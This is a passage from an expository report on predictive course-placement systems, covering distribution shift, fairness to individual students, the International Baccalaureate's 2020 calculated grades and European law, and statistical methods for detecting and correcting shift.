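A proxy is useful only while it keeps its relationship to the thing it stands for, so recording more won't always help a college, though these studies might suggest it. Suppose the college can't find out who took the summer course, but it knows which school each student attended. Half of the 400 middle scorers come from Northside, where 90% took the course, and half come from other schools, where 10% did. Of the Northside students, 76% would pass, compared with 44% of the others. If the college uses school as a feature, it lets in only the middle scorers from Northside and misplaces 136 of the 400. If it doesn't, it lets in all 400, and 160 fail.

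Then Northside drops the summer course and the other schools start it, so that the two rates swap. Half the middle scorers have still taken it, and 60% of the group would still pass:

| Middle scorers misplaced | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| System without the school | 160 | 160 |
| System with the school | 136 | 264 |

After the swap, the more detailed system admits 200 students, of whom 44% pass, and keeps out 200 others, of whom 76% would have passed. Including the extra variable prevented 24 wrong placements in the old cohort but causes 104 more in the new one. The system with the extra variable would have scored better in ordinary tests on held-back records.

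One proposed safeguard is to use only variables that cause the outcome, because a cause is expected to keep its effect in new settings, while a mere correlation may not. In theory, a model based on the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error, however much the features change. This guarantee holds only if the data include every direct cause of the outcome and those causes continue to affect the outcome in the same way.

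Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks, most of them from TableShift. For each task they drew up a strict list of features that almost certainly affect the outcome and a longer list of features that plausibly do. For diabetes, for example, education was on the strict list, and high blood pressure was on neither because diabetes can cause it. They trained many kinds of model on each list and on all the features, and tested every model on groups seen in training and on groups left out of it.

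In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were more accurate on both familiar and new groups. The longer list also beat the strict one. Using only causes didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between familiar and new groups. In the two education tasks, the strict list had 9 of the 15 features for ASSISTments and 11 of 118 for predicting colleges' completion rates. Models were also more accurate on new groups when they were given features that the outcome causes, but a placement system can't use these, since they don't exist until after the course.

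*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects to how the study chose its causal features. Several of them had an unstable relationship to the outcome, while some non-causal features had a stable one, so the larger set had an obvious advantage. The paper argues that the study should have checked stability before choosing. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Nastl and Hardt also say that the theory is sound and that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. In their simulations, causal features did best only when the shift was strong.

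The finding is a reason for a college to keep useful variables even if they aren't causes. It doesn't show that every extra variable helps, since the experiments compared whole lists of variables and didn't include course placement. A college can at least check whether each variable has had a steady relationship to passing in past cohorts, though this would not have revealed the swap at Northside, which happened only in the new cohort.

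### Individual and school-level variables in Wisconsin

The value of extra variables also depends on the decision. Wisconsin's early-warning system combined facts about individual students with facts about their schools and districts. Perdomo and colleagues used data on more than 200,000 students to measure what the individual facts added. Adding them to the school and district facts improved the system's predictions only slightly. Within the same school environment, test scores and other individual features were only weakly related to graduation.

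The slight gain made no practical difference to targeting help. The state wanted to find a group of students who were not already very likely to graduate, and it could do so from school-level facts alone. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that helping students chosen this way would raise graduation at least as much as helping those chosen by individual scores, and would be cheaper and easier to explain.

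They also estimated whether the system had helped students by comparing those just above and below the threshold for a higher-risk category. Being placed in that category appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, but the 95% range ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect could be zero. The help itself was an omitted variable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so a model trained on later cohorts could not account for it.

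Perdomo and colleagues link their result to the wide social and economic differences between Wisconsin's school districts, and caution against applying it to places such as New York City. Their result also concerns where to send help across a whole state. A college has to distinguish between students from the same school, and if it used only school-level facts, it would have to give them all the same placement. In the New York State trial, students' own grades improved the predictions, while knowing which school they attended added little.

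## When a placement is unjust to the student

In Wisconsin, schools' records were enough to decide where to send extra help. But if a college keeps a student out of a course because of such a record, the student may have a grievance even if the record predicts well. Students can object that the prediction is wrong, that the system's errors affect some groups more than others, or that the college has judged them by other people's results. Resolving one of these complaints may not resolve the others.

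Better data can cure a wrong prediction, such as a 60% chance for middle scorers who now pass at 45%. Unequal errors can persist even when every prediction is right. Suppose a college takes students from two districts. East sends 1,000 students like those in the original record. West sends 500 low, 300 middle and 200 high scorers, with the same pass rate at each score. With a 50% cut-off, the college holds back the low scorers from both:

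| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Students who would pass | 600 | 510 |
| … of whom the college holds back | 90 (15%) | 150 (29%) |
| Students who would fail | 400 | 490 |
| … of whom the college lets in | 190 (48%) | 140 (29%) |

The college holds back capable students from West at twice the rate of those from East. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites the general theorem behind this, that a calibrated system can't guarantee equal false-positive rates for two groups with different success rates. The college could use a lower cut-off for West, but it would then give different placements to students with the same predicted chance of success.

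Suppose the college also uses a student's school as a feature. Of 100 middle scorers from one school, 40 would pass the advanced course, and the system gives each a 40% chance. These predictions are calibrated, and the cut-off sends all 100 to the preparatory course. One of them has already passed an equivalent course at evening classes, but the college never asked about that. Students from other schools got into the advanced course with the same test score. The system kept her out because of how earlier students from her school had done. She could object to that even if the system's errors were equally common in every group.

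### The case for individual treatment

At its most demanding, her complaint is that a college should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, says this idea underlies many calls to moderate algorithms with human judgement, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully meet this demand.

In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that we can treat people as individuals and still make statistical generalisations about them, provided we respect their individuality. In a later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson says that this respect means taking due account of what a person's "self-defining choices" convey. By this standard, the evening-class student has a strong complaint, because she chose to do extra work and the college ignored it. The 60 students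 who were ill on the day of the test have a weaker complaint, because they didn't choose to be ill.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, focus on missing facts instead. Their example is a skilled driver who has to pay more for car insurance because other owners of red sports cars have had many accidents. The driver may demand individual treatment, but even an insurer that puts a recording device in the car can interpret the recordings only by comparing them with other drivers'. Following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, they conclude that the driver's real complaint is that the insurer left out a relevant fact. By this standard, a student has as much reason to object to a placement that ignores an illness as to one that ignores evening classes.

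It also matters whether students can change the facts that decide their placement. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that people have no way to earn a different result when a decision is based on things they can't change. A student can retake a test, but can't change how earlier students at the same school scored.

Wang and colleagues more broadly criticize what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. One of their examples is a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades. They argue that such systems share seven flaws, including distribution shift, and that people should regard any such system as illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. In one case of distribution shift, developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions to build an American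 tool for pre-trial decisions. Violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common in some places that adopted the tool as in those cases, so its risk thresholds led courts to detain too many people. One of the eight systems Wang and colleagues examined closely was EAB Navigate, which predicts which students will drop out. They had only partial evidence about most of the seven flaws in it, but concrete evidence that students lacked an adequate way to contest its predictions.

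### Generalisation, human error and cost

Schauer's point defeats the most demanding version of the complaint, because a teacher who thinks a student will cope is also generalising from other students, even without calculating anything. But a teacher can assess circumstances that no past student faced, which a placement system can't. If a fire alarm interrupted one student's test, and this had never happened before, the record would contain no pass rate for students in that position, but a teacher could still see why the alarm matters. This supports Binns's case for human judgement, though only as a supplement to prediction.

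Teachers also make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. Suppose that 20 of the 100 middle scorers from the school have passed an equivalent course. Of these, 16 would pass the advanced course, compared with 24 of the other 80. The system holds everyone back, so it misplaces the 40 who would pass. A teacher who let in exactly those 20 with the equivalent course would misplace only 28. Each student the teacher also let in from the other 80 would add 0.4 misplacements on average, so letting in 30 of them would bring the average total back to 40.

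Gathering more information also costs money and reduces privacy. Schauer and others argue that a decision-maker may ignore a relevant fact if the burden of obtaining it outweighs its value. Insurers' recording devices are intrusive, and it would also be intrusive for a college to demand medical records from every applicant to help the few who had been ill.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that people are often able and willing to volunteer a fact with little effort, but that automated systems may leave no place for it. They describe software for assessing people's need for a caregiver at home, which included a question about foot problems. An assessor answered that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. They also ask whose gains and losses count. Reading one student's certificate may benefit the college little but the student a great deal.

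Despite these replies, a student can still fairly object if the college could easily have obtained the missing fact, the placement mattered, and the student had no way to get the fact considered. The evening-class student meets the first condition because she has a certificate. A student who would have succeeded through unusual determination does not meet it if nobody could have measured that determination beforehand.

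Wang and colleagues think a system needs more justification when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere, and when it imposes a burden rather than distributing an opportunity. A remedial course is far less serious than jail, but it can set a student back for years, as it did for students the formula moved down in the New York State trial.

In Wake County, a parent or teacher can request a higher placement. A student there therefore has a weaker complaint about being unable to get a fact considered than a similar student at a college that doesn't allow such requests.

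Colleges can address this narrower complaint without giving up schools' records, by letting stronger evidence about a particular student override them. The records are useful because schools grade to different standards, as UC San Diego's workgroup found in California. A college that ignored this would underrate students from strict schools and overrate those from generous ones.

### Near-equal students on either side of a cut-off

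A cut-off can also place similar students differently when no fact is missing. In the earlier algebra projection, one more point on the second past test would have lifted the student over a 70% cut-off. Changing a placement over one point breaks the similarity condition described earlier. The difference may also reflect only random variation, since even with data on 400 past students, a college can't reliably tell a true chance of 49% from one of 51%.

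The choice matters much more to these students than to the college's overall results. Take 100 students who each have a 49% chance of passing, at a college with a 50% cut-off. If the college lets them all in, 51 fail, and if it holds them all back, it keeps out 49 who would have passed. The cut-off prevents only two misplacements per 100 students. A college could therefore treat such cases differently with very little effect on its overall results, for instance by offering a second test to everyone within a few points of the cut-off. That would also cost much less than retesting the whole cohort.

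Where places are scarce, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which selects at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that people are unlikely to tolerate admissions officers who decide by flipping a coin. That objection has less force when the evidence doesn't distinguish between the applicants. But the minimum standard is another cut-off, and a student just below it has no chance of admission. A college could avoid this sudden change by raising the chance of admission steadily, say from zero at a predicted chance of 40% to certainty at 60%. Within that range, a one-point difference in predicted chance would change a student's chance of admission by five points instead of deciding whether they get in.

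### The International Baccalaureate's grades in 2020

The International Baccalaureate Organization (IBO) runs school programmes in more than 150 countries. It cancelled its May 2020 exams because of Covid-19 and calculated grades instead. More than 170,000 students received results, according to Cyndecka's *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*. The IBO later counted 86,657 Diploma Programme candidates in that session.

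The model had three components: coursework, the grades that teachers predicted, and "school context". O'Hare and Amparbeng explain in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* that external examiners had reviewed the coursework, but the IBO did not disclose how much weight each component carried. Cyndecka quotes the IBO's description of the school factor, which used "historical prediction data" and was the same for every student in a given school, subject and level.

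That phrase suggests a correction for teachers who had predicted too generously in the past, though the IBO published too little to confirm it. Suppose a school's predictions had usually been half a grade too high. Taking half a grade off every new prediction would make the school's grades right on average, but it would penalise any student whose teacher had predicted accurately. Whether the factor measured past results or past predictions, the IBO was judging students partly by records that were not their own.

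Thousands of students got grades well below their teachers' predictions, and many missed university entry requirements. In Norway, graduates and their parents wrote to the government, and on July 16, 2020, the Ministry of Education and Research passed their concerns on to the IBO in its *Request for information regarding the assessment and awarding model*.

Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* records that the organisation insisted its model was not an algorithm and that average scores were in line with earlier years, but declined to publish the model. The organisation had submitted the model to Ofqual, England's exam regulator, before using it, according to *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020). Steady averages are a weak defence against these complaints, because handing out the previous year's grades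 at random would also have kept the average steady.

Norway's data protection authority took up the case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data, which covers students' grades. The IBO is based in Switzerland, but the law applies to organisations abroad that offer services to people in the European Economic Area, which includes Norway. On August 8 the authority notified the IBO that it intended to order the grades redone.

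The authority argued that the grades were unfair because they depended partly on how other students at the same school had done, rather than on what each student had demonstrably achieved. A good student at a school without high scorers in the past would be at a disadvantage, and schools new to the programme had fewer past results to draw on. The University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR* quotes Tobias Judin, the authority's head of international work, as saying that the model had confined students to a segment "even though all students are different". The authority also found that the IBO had not explained its method well enough for grades of such importance.

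The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. Cyndecka notes that the EU's Court of Justice had already applied this requirement to the assessment of students' work. The authority said the 2020 grades were inaccurate, in a statement reproduced by the newsletter Privacy Kit. According to O'Hare and Amparbeng, the authority reasoned that school context might not reflect a student's real ability or how the student would have done in the exam.

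The fairness argument is more convincing than the accuracy argument. Since nobody sat the exam, there was no true exam grade to compare with the calculated one. A school factor might also have made the grades more accurate on average while making some students' grades worse. If any prediction that relies on other people's results counts as inaccurate data, the same objection applies to every system in this report. The fairness argument doesn't depend on whether the grades were inaccurate, because the students had coursework of their own, university places were at stake, and the IBO had not told them how it combined the evidence.

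On August 17, four days before its reply to the authority was due, the IBO announced that it would adjust the results. The adjustment would use predicted grades and coursework, and no student's grade would fall, according to Gulf News' *Board announces decision after students around the world complained about low grades* (2020). A week later, many students were still unhappy because their results remained tied to the model. Mishcon de Reya wrote on August 28 in *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) that the IBO had responded to the concerns "at least in part". In September, a law firm was discussing a legal challenge with parents and students, according to Tes' *Legal challenge possible over IB results* (2020).

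It is unclear whether the Norwegian authority ever made its order final. A draft order isn't binding, though O'Hare and Amparbeng treat this one as barring the IBO from using the model again for Norwegian students. The case shows how one regulator reasoned, but it doesn't settle what the law requires.

### Legal duties in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Even then, the people affected must normally be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Cyndecka points out that using teachers' predictions as an input doesn't take a system outside this rule. A system falls outside it only if a person reviews the case and can consider other factors in the final decision.

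The EU's AI Act adds duties for the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that determine admission, assign people to educational institutions, evaluate learning outcomes or assess the level of education a person will receive. A system that learns from past students which course a new student should take would normally fall under the last category. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people, so it would not cover a cut-off score that staff set by hand.

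The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document how the system works, state how accurate it is and design it so that people can oversee it. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and setting the system is meant for. Developers must also monitor how the system performs in use, which matters because data that were representative at first can stop being so when a new cohort differs.

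A college that uses such a system must assign its oversight to competent staff with the authority to intervene. It must also monitor the system and tell students that it uses the system in decisions about them. Public colleges must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. If a decision seriously harms a person's interests, the Act gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

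The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. For uses on the Act's list, including education, they now apply from December 2, 2027. The National Law Review reported the change in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The GDPR's rules already apply.

### What an appeal must allow

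An explanation alone would not change the evening-class student's placement, nor would an appeal that only checked the record for mistakes. The college has recorded her score and school correctly, and 40% is the correct pass rate for middle scorers from that school, so running the model again with the same features would give the same result.

She can spot the omission only if she knows which facts the college used, what chance it predicted for her and where the cut-off was. Wang and colleagues say that people should be able to see the data about them and details of the model, and should have an accessible way to get a decision reviewed and corrected. When a fact has been omitted, the reviewer also has to accept evidence that the system has no field for, and needs the power to overrule the prediction.

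The reviewer must then decide how much the new fact matters. If the college knows that 16 of 20 similar students who had taken an equivalent course passed, it can raise her predicted chance of passing from 40% to 80%. It has no such rate for a rare event such as the fire alarm. In that case, it could give the student another test, or let the student try the advanced course for two weeks while holding a place in the preparatory one.

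An appeal can succeed too late to help the student. The IBO's adjustment came about six weeks after its results, and Cyndecka doubted whether it would help students get the university places they had missed. A college needs to hold some places back until it has heard appeals, because otherwise it must either turn away students who win or displace others.

Students with confident parents or helpful teachers are more likely to know that they can appeal, so they could gain the most from a procedure meant to make placement fairer. The college could reduce this advantage by asking every student, before placement, whether anything about their preparation is missing from the record.

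All this takes staff time. Wang and colleagues argue that adequate appeals undercut the savings that make automated decisions attractive, and none of the eight systems they examined seemed to provide them. But some of the work can reduce later appeals. For example, if several students a year bring in evening-class certificates, the college can add a question about equivalent courses to its application form and record how those students do.

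## Detecting a shift and correcting for it

An appeal can correct one student's placement, but if the predictions are wrong for a whole cohort, the college has to find the error itself. For evidence, it has earlier cohorts' records before it uses the system and new students' scores when they apply, but the new students' results often come a year or more later.

### Tests on later cohorts and other schools

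Training on earlier cohorts and testing on later ones is harder when outcomes take years. If a school district wants to predict in ninth grade, the first year of American high school, who will graduate, training on the ninth-graders of 2018 and testing on those of 2019 would use graduation results that nobody had in 2019. *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)* proposes the stricter rule that every outcome in the training data must come before the test students' features. This requires eight years of data for predictions in ninth grade and 24 years for predictions in first grade.

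The study applied this rule to about 740,000 students in 76 American school districts. It trained models on the ninth-graders of 2006 and tested them on each later cohort up to 2020. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.85 on 2006 students left out of the training data and 0.84 on the ninth-graders of 2020. The AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.86 to 0.78. The simpler model lost more here, but in Lee and colleagues' tests on exercise answers, the two simplest models lost the least AUC. A college therefore can't tell from a model's complexity how long it will last.

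The national figures also don't show local failures. The study examined four large districts separately, and in one the AUC fell rapidly, even during the years that supplied the training data. A steady AUC elsewhere doesn't mean that the predicted probabilities were still accurate.

A weaker test leaves out one cohort at a time and trains the model on all the others. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout in engineering, did this with 15 entry cohorts and described it as mimicking real use. The test can expose an unusual cohort, but it lets the model learn from students who entered after the ones it is tested on, and a college making a real prediction has no data on later students.

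A college that expects students from unfamiliar schools should leave whole schools out of training and test the model on them. A random split puts classmates on both sides, so the model can learn a school's typical results and score better in the test than it would at a new school. *A Calculus Gradient* (Gutiérrez, 2026) used held-out schools to test whether district poverty and a school's course enrolments help predict first-year grades at the University of Texas at San Antonio.

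Student models have transferred to new settings with mixed results. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that models trained on one course predicted poorly in another, but training on many other courses was the best practical option for four of six new courses. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023) trained models on first-year students from before autumn 2019 and tested them on that autumn's. Models from other institutions usually performed about as well as local ones for each group of students. This result can't be compared directly with the 34.5-point loss at new schools in the ASSISTments test, because it was measured in AUC rather than accuracy.

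### Comparing a new cohort's scores with the old ones

Once the new students' scores arrive, the college can run a two-sample test. This asks how often two samples from the same distribution would differ by as much as the old and new cohorts do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of students who score *x* or less. In the running example, 30% of past students scored low, and 70% scored low or middle. In the weaker cohort of 500 low, 300 middle and 200 high scorers, these shares are 50% and 80%, so *D* is 0.20. With 1,000 students in each cohort, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time. If the new cohort had just 50 students, the threshold would be about 0.20, and the test would miss a real change of this size about half the time.

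Many firms use the population stability index instead. With *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ as the old and new shares in each score band, it is

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The usual alarm level for the index is 0.2. The weaker cohort's index is 0.17, so it sets off no alarm, even though the KS test leaves no real doubt that the mix has changed. In small groups, the same threshold can cause false alarms. With ten equal bands and a large record of past students, chance alone gives an average index of about 9 divided by the number of new students, which is 0.18 for a group of 50.

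Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured such false alarms by drawing a fresh batch of people each day for 30 days from an unchanging dataset on adults' incomes. With 50 people a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200, it raised one on an average of 1.6 days. The KS test averaged less than half a false alarm per 30 days at every batch size.

A college may check for shift only once a year, but it checks many features. If it tests 20 independent features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes false alarms rarer and real changes harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list the same number with and without it, so the experiment is poor evidence for that benefit.

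Testing features one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine, such as more students with high maths and low reading scores. Duan and colleagues recommend using a simple classifier that tells old records from new ones, like the one described earlier for estimating importance weights. If its error rate is *ε*, the distance between the cohorts is

*d* = 2(1 − 2*ε*).

For the weaker cohort, the best rule is to guess "new" for low scorers and "old" for everyone else. It misclassifies 30% of the old students and 50% of the new ones, so *ε* is 0.4 and the estimate of *d*, the distance in Ben-David's error bound, is also 0.4.

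Another approach is to compare the model's predictions for the two cohorts, which *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) contrasts with comparing features. Comparing predictions ignores changes in features that the model hardly uses. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that two-sample tests worked best when a trained classifier first reduced each case to a few numbers.

A positive result from any of these tests shows that the mix of students has changed, but not that the predictions have become worse. The weaker cohort, for example, may still have the old pass rate at each score. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises feature tests for raising alarms over harmless shifts of this kind, and instead tracks disagreement between models. Several models can fit the old record equally well and still make different predictions for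 new students. If their predictions differ more than before, the record is a poor basis for predicting those students' results.

A negative result proves even less, since a concept shift can leave the mix of scores unchanged. If the pass rate of middle scorers falls from 60% to 45%, the models' predictions will still agree with one another, because all the models learned the old 60% rate.

### Checking predictions against results

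Only outcomes show directly whether the predictions have become worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring practice, notes that checks on performance require outcomes, while checks on features can be done without them but may detect changes that don't affect performance.

When the results arrive, the college should compare predicted and observed pass rates separately for each group, because an overall comparison can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the predicted pass rate for middle scorers is 60%. If 75% of those from one school pass and 45% of an equal number from another do, the overall rate is still 60%, as predicted.

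In the running example, the fall from 60% to 45% among 400 middle scorers was about six standard errors, far too large to be chance. Now suppose there are only 20 such students and 9 pass. The gap is again 15 points, but if the prediction were right, the observed rate would have a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 11 percentage points,

so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. Even if the true rate were 60%, nine or fewer would pass about one time in eight.

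That result doesn't show that the prediction was right either. With 9 passes out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 67%. The college needs about 85 students in the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point fall at the 5% level. It could pool five cohorts of 20, which would make the same gap about three standard errors, but that takes five years and assumes the gap stays the same. A school that sends four students a year would need more than 20 years to send 85. The college also has no results from students it held back, so it can't check its predictions for them without admitting some of them.

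Coursework and mid-term exams can give an earlier warning. But if a college keeps testing for a shift as results accumulate, it will raise too many false alarms. Ten tests at the 5% level, one after each equal batch of results, give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) provides a test that limits the false-alarm rate over the whole period, however often the college checks. The test raises an alarm only if performance is significantly worse than in training, so it can ignore harmless shifts. It can also use outcomes that arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that also limits false alarms and is designed to detect harmful shifts sooner on average.

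### Recalibration

The simplest correction, recalibration, keeps the model and adjusts its predicted probabilities. The adjustment can be a single number for everyone or a separate correction for each group.

In the example, the old system put 400 middle and 300 high scorers in the advanced course and predicted 510 passes, but only 450 passed. Multiplying every student's predicted odds of passing by 0.63 lowers the predicted total to 450. The predicted chance for middle scorers becomes 49%, which is closer to the true 45% and just below the 50% cut-off. But the predicted chance for high scorers falls from a correct 90% to 85%, and the one for low scorers falls from 30% to 21%, although the college has no new results for low scorers. If the true rate for middle scorers had been 47%, the same method would have given them 50.2% and left them all in the advanced course.

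Correcting each group separately avoids this, but in a small group the correction mostly reflects chance variation. As a compromise, the college can combine the old prediction with the new result. If it treats the old prediction of 60% as if it came from 80 students, then 9 passes among 20 new students change the prediction to (48 + 9)/100, or 57%. The right weight for the old prediction depends on how much pass rates have usually varied from cohort to cohort, which the college can estimate from its records.

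Such a correction helps only later cohorts, and only if the change lasts. If one disrupted school year caused the fall to 45%, a college that recalibrates to 45% will underrate students once schooling returns to normal.

### Refitting on recent cohorts

Refitting means training the model again on newer records. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes between keeping the full history and using a sliding window, which drops the oldest data as new data arrive. A short window is more up to date but includes data from fewer students.

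Suppose the pass rate for middle scorers is near 60% and falls by one point a year, and the college predicts it by averaging the last *m* cohorts of *n* students each. The average is out of date by (*m* + 1)/2 points and has a variance of 0.24/(*mn*). The typical error, in percentage points, combines the two:

| Cohorts in the average | 400 middle scorers a year | 20 middle scorers a year |
|---|---|---|
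| 1 | 2.6 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The large college does best with two cohorts and the small one with six. A sudden change would favour a shorter window than either.

Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, studied this choice with records of 1,307,789 students at 23 American community colleges. They predicted which of the 2021 entrants would return for a second year, starting with recent training data and adding one earlier cohort at a time, back to 2010. Older data steadily improved the AUC at some colleges and made little difference at others. At a third group, performance improved at first and then declined as they added more cohorts.

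In their simulations, concept shift caused this decline and covariate shift alone did not. The evidence from the real colleges is less clear, because neither kind of shift was significantly associated with performance overall, and concept shift had a clear negative association only in the largest third of training sets. AUC also tended to differ more between groups of students that had undergone different amounts of concept shift. A window that suits most students may therefore be too long for some.

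Refitting every year isn't always worthwhile. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) bases the decision on the resources retraining takes, the harm from mistakes and the model's likely future performance. The graduation study described above argues that stable models need less frequent refitting, which also lets schools keep less personal data. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making predictions while staff prepare the new one. If results from the advanced course come in June and the college places new students in May, the new cohort gets the old model's predictions even if staff refit the model immediately.

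A college could also remove variables that are likely to change, but this can make predictions worse. Hospitals differ in which tests they order and when, and because these patterns also change over time, developers often discard them. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on intensive-care patients who arrived on weekdays and tested them on those who arrived at weekends. Ignoring the patterns made predictions worse and made the models transfer less well. The marker for a missing transcript in the New York State trial could likewise be worth keeping, even though its meaning may change.

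### Training for the worst case

All the remedies so far need results from recent students. Distributionally robust optimisation needs none, because it prepares the model in advance for a range of possible changes. Ordinary training looks for the settings *θ* with the lowest average loss on past data. The robust version looks for

min over *θ* of max over *H* of E_*H*[*L*(*θ*; X, Y)],

where *H* stands for any distribution in a set that the developer considers plausible. A common version, GroupDRO, divides the record into groups, such as cohorts or schools, and minimises the loss in whichever group is worst.

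Suppose middle scorers passed at 60% in one past cohort and 45% in another of the same size. Ordinary training on both predicts 52.5%. If the loss is squared error, the worst-case method predicts 50%, since any other prediction would have a larger loss in one of the two cohorts. With a cut-off of 50%, both methods put every middle scorer in the advanced course. The worst-case prediction limits the size of the error, but it doesn't show which of the two cohorts the next one will resemble.

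Duan and colleagues compared such methods on two real datasets. On the retailer's customers, ordinary training had an average AUC of 0.659 after the promotion, GroupDRO had 0.670, and their own method, which also allows for concept shift, had 0.689. All three were well below the 0.729 from before the promotion. For predicting deaths in intensive care, they trained on three American regions and tested on the fourth, and the corresponding figures were 0.852, 0.868 and 0.914.

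They attribute the smaller gains on the retail data to stronger concept shift. Most robust methods look for features whose relationship to the outcome stays the same everywhere, and the promotion had reversed one of the most important relationships. The methods also use differences within the training data to learn which changes to expect, so a change larger than those can harm their predictions as much as an ordinary model's. Training for a wider set of possible changes gives more protection but makes predictions too cautious when little changes. Earlier benchmarks on images and text had already found little benefit, and Gardner and colleagues cite several in which many robust methods did no better than ordinary training.

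### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outcomes and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Suppose the college wants the set to contain the true outcome for at least 85% of students. It notes the chance that the system gave to the actual result of each past student in a group the model didn't train on. That chance is 60% for a middle scorer who passed and 40% for one who failed. The college then finds the highest chance that at least 85% of these students' results meet or exceed.

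In the original record, 880 of 1,000 students had a result to which the system gave a chance of 40% or more, and only 720 had one of 60% or more. The level is therefore 40%, and a new student's set contains every outcome with at least that chance. Low scorers get "fail", high scorers get "pass" and middle scorers get "pass or fail". (The exact method makes a small adjustment for the number of students.)

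These sets are right for 88% of students overall, but for only 70% of low scorers. *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (2024) discusses this weakness, where sets that are reliable on average fail for particular groups. The average can also fall below the target when the cohort changes. In the cohort with 500 low scorers, the sets are right for 83% of students. If the mix stays the same but 55% of low scorers now pass, the figure is about 80%.

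Real failures can be much larger. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) built sets of possible diagnoses for kidney disease that were meant to include the true diagnosis 90% of the time. Four of five models met that target on test patients from the original dataset. On patients from a different hospital dataset, every model's sets included the true diagnosis less than 25% of the time.

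Researchers have extended the coverage guarantee to some shifts. Accurate importance weights can restore it under covariate shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives limits on the lost coverage and uses new cases without outcomes to reduce it. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, built such a limit into model training. On six datasets, they reduced the gap between promised and actual coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. But if the pass rate changes while the features stay the same, new features alone can't reveal the lost coverage.

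A valid prediction set may also be useless for placement, as when it contains both "pass" and "fail" for a middle scorer. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) makes this point about prediction intervals that become too wide to inform a decision, and says that a system then needs a reliable way to abstain.

### Abstention

A system that abstains makes no prediction for some students and passes their cases to a person or a further test. As a simple example, SAS makes no projection in Virginia for students with fewer than two past scores.

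One way to choose the cases is by the model's uncertainty. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested this on models that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. It ran each neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much the predictions varied. The models abstained on the most uncertain fifth of cases, where their error rate was 1.45 to 1.60 times the rate on the rest. They abstained least often on the weakest quarter of students, at 16–17%, so the method didn't simply hand weak students to teachers.

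But the gain is modest. Those ratios imply that the error rate on the remaining cases was only about 8–11% lower than the models' error rate on all cases. Somebody has to review a fifth of the cases to get that improvement, and whether those cases turn out better depends on what the reviewer knows.

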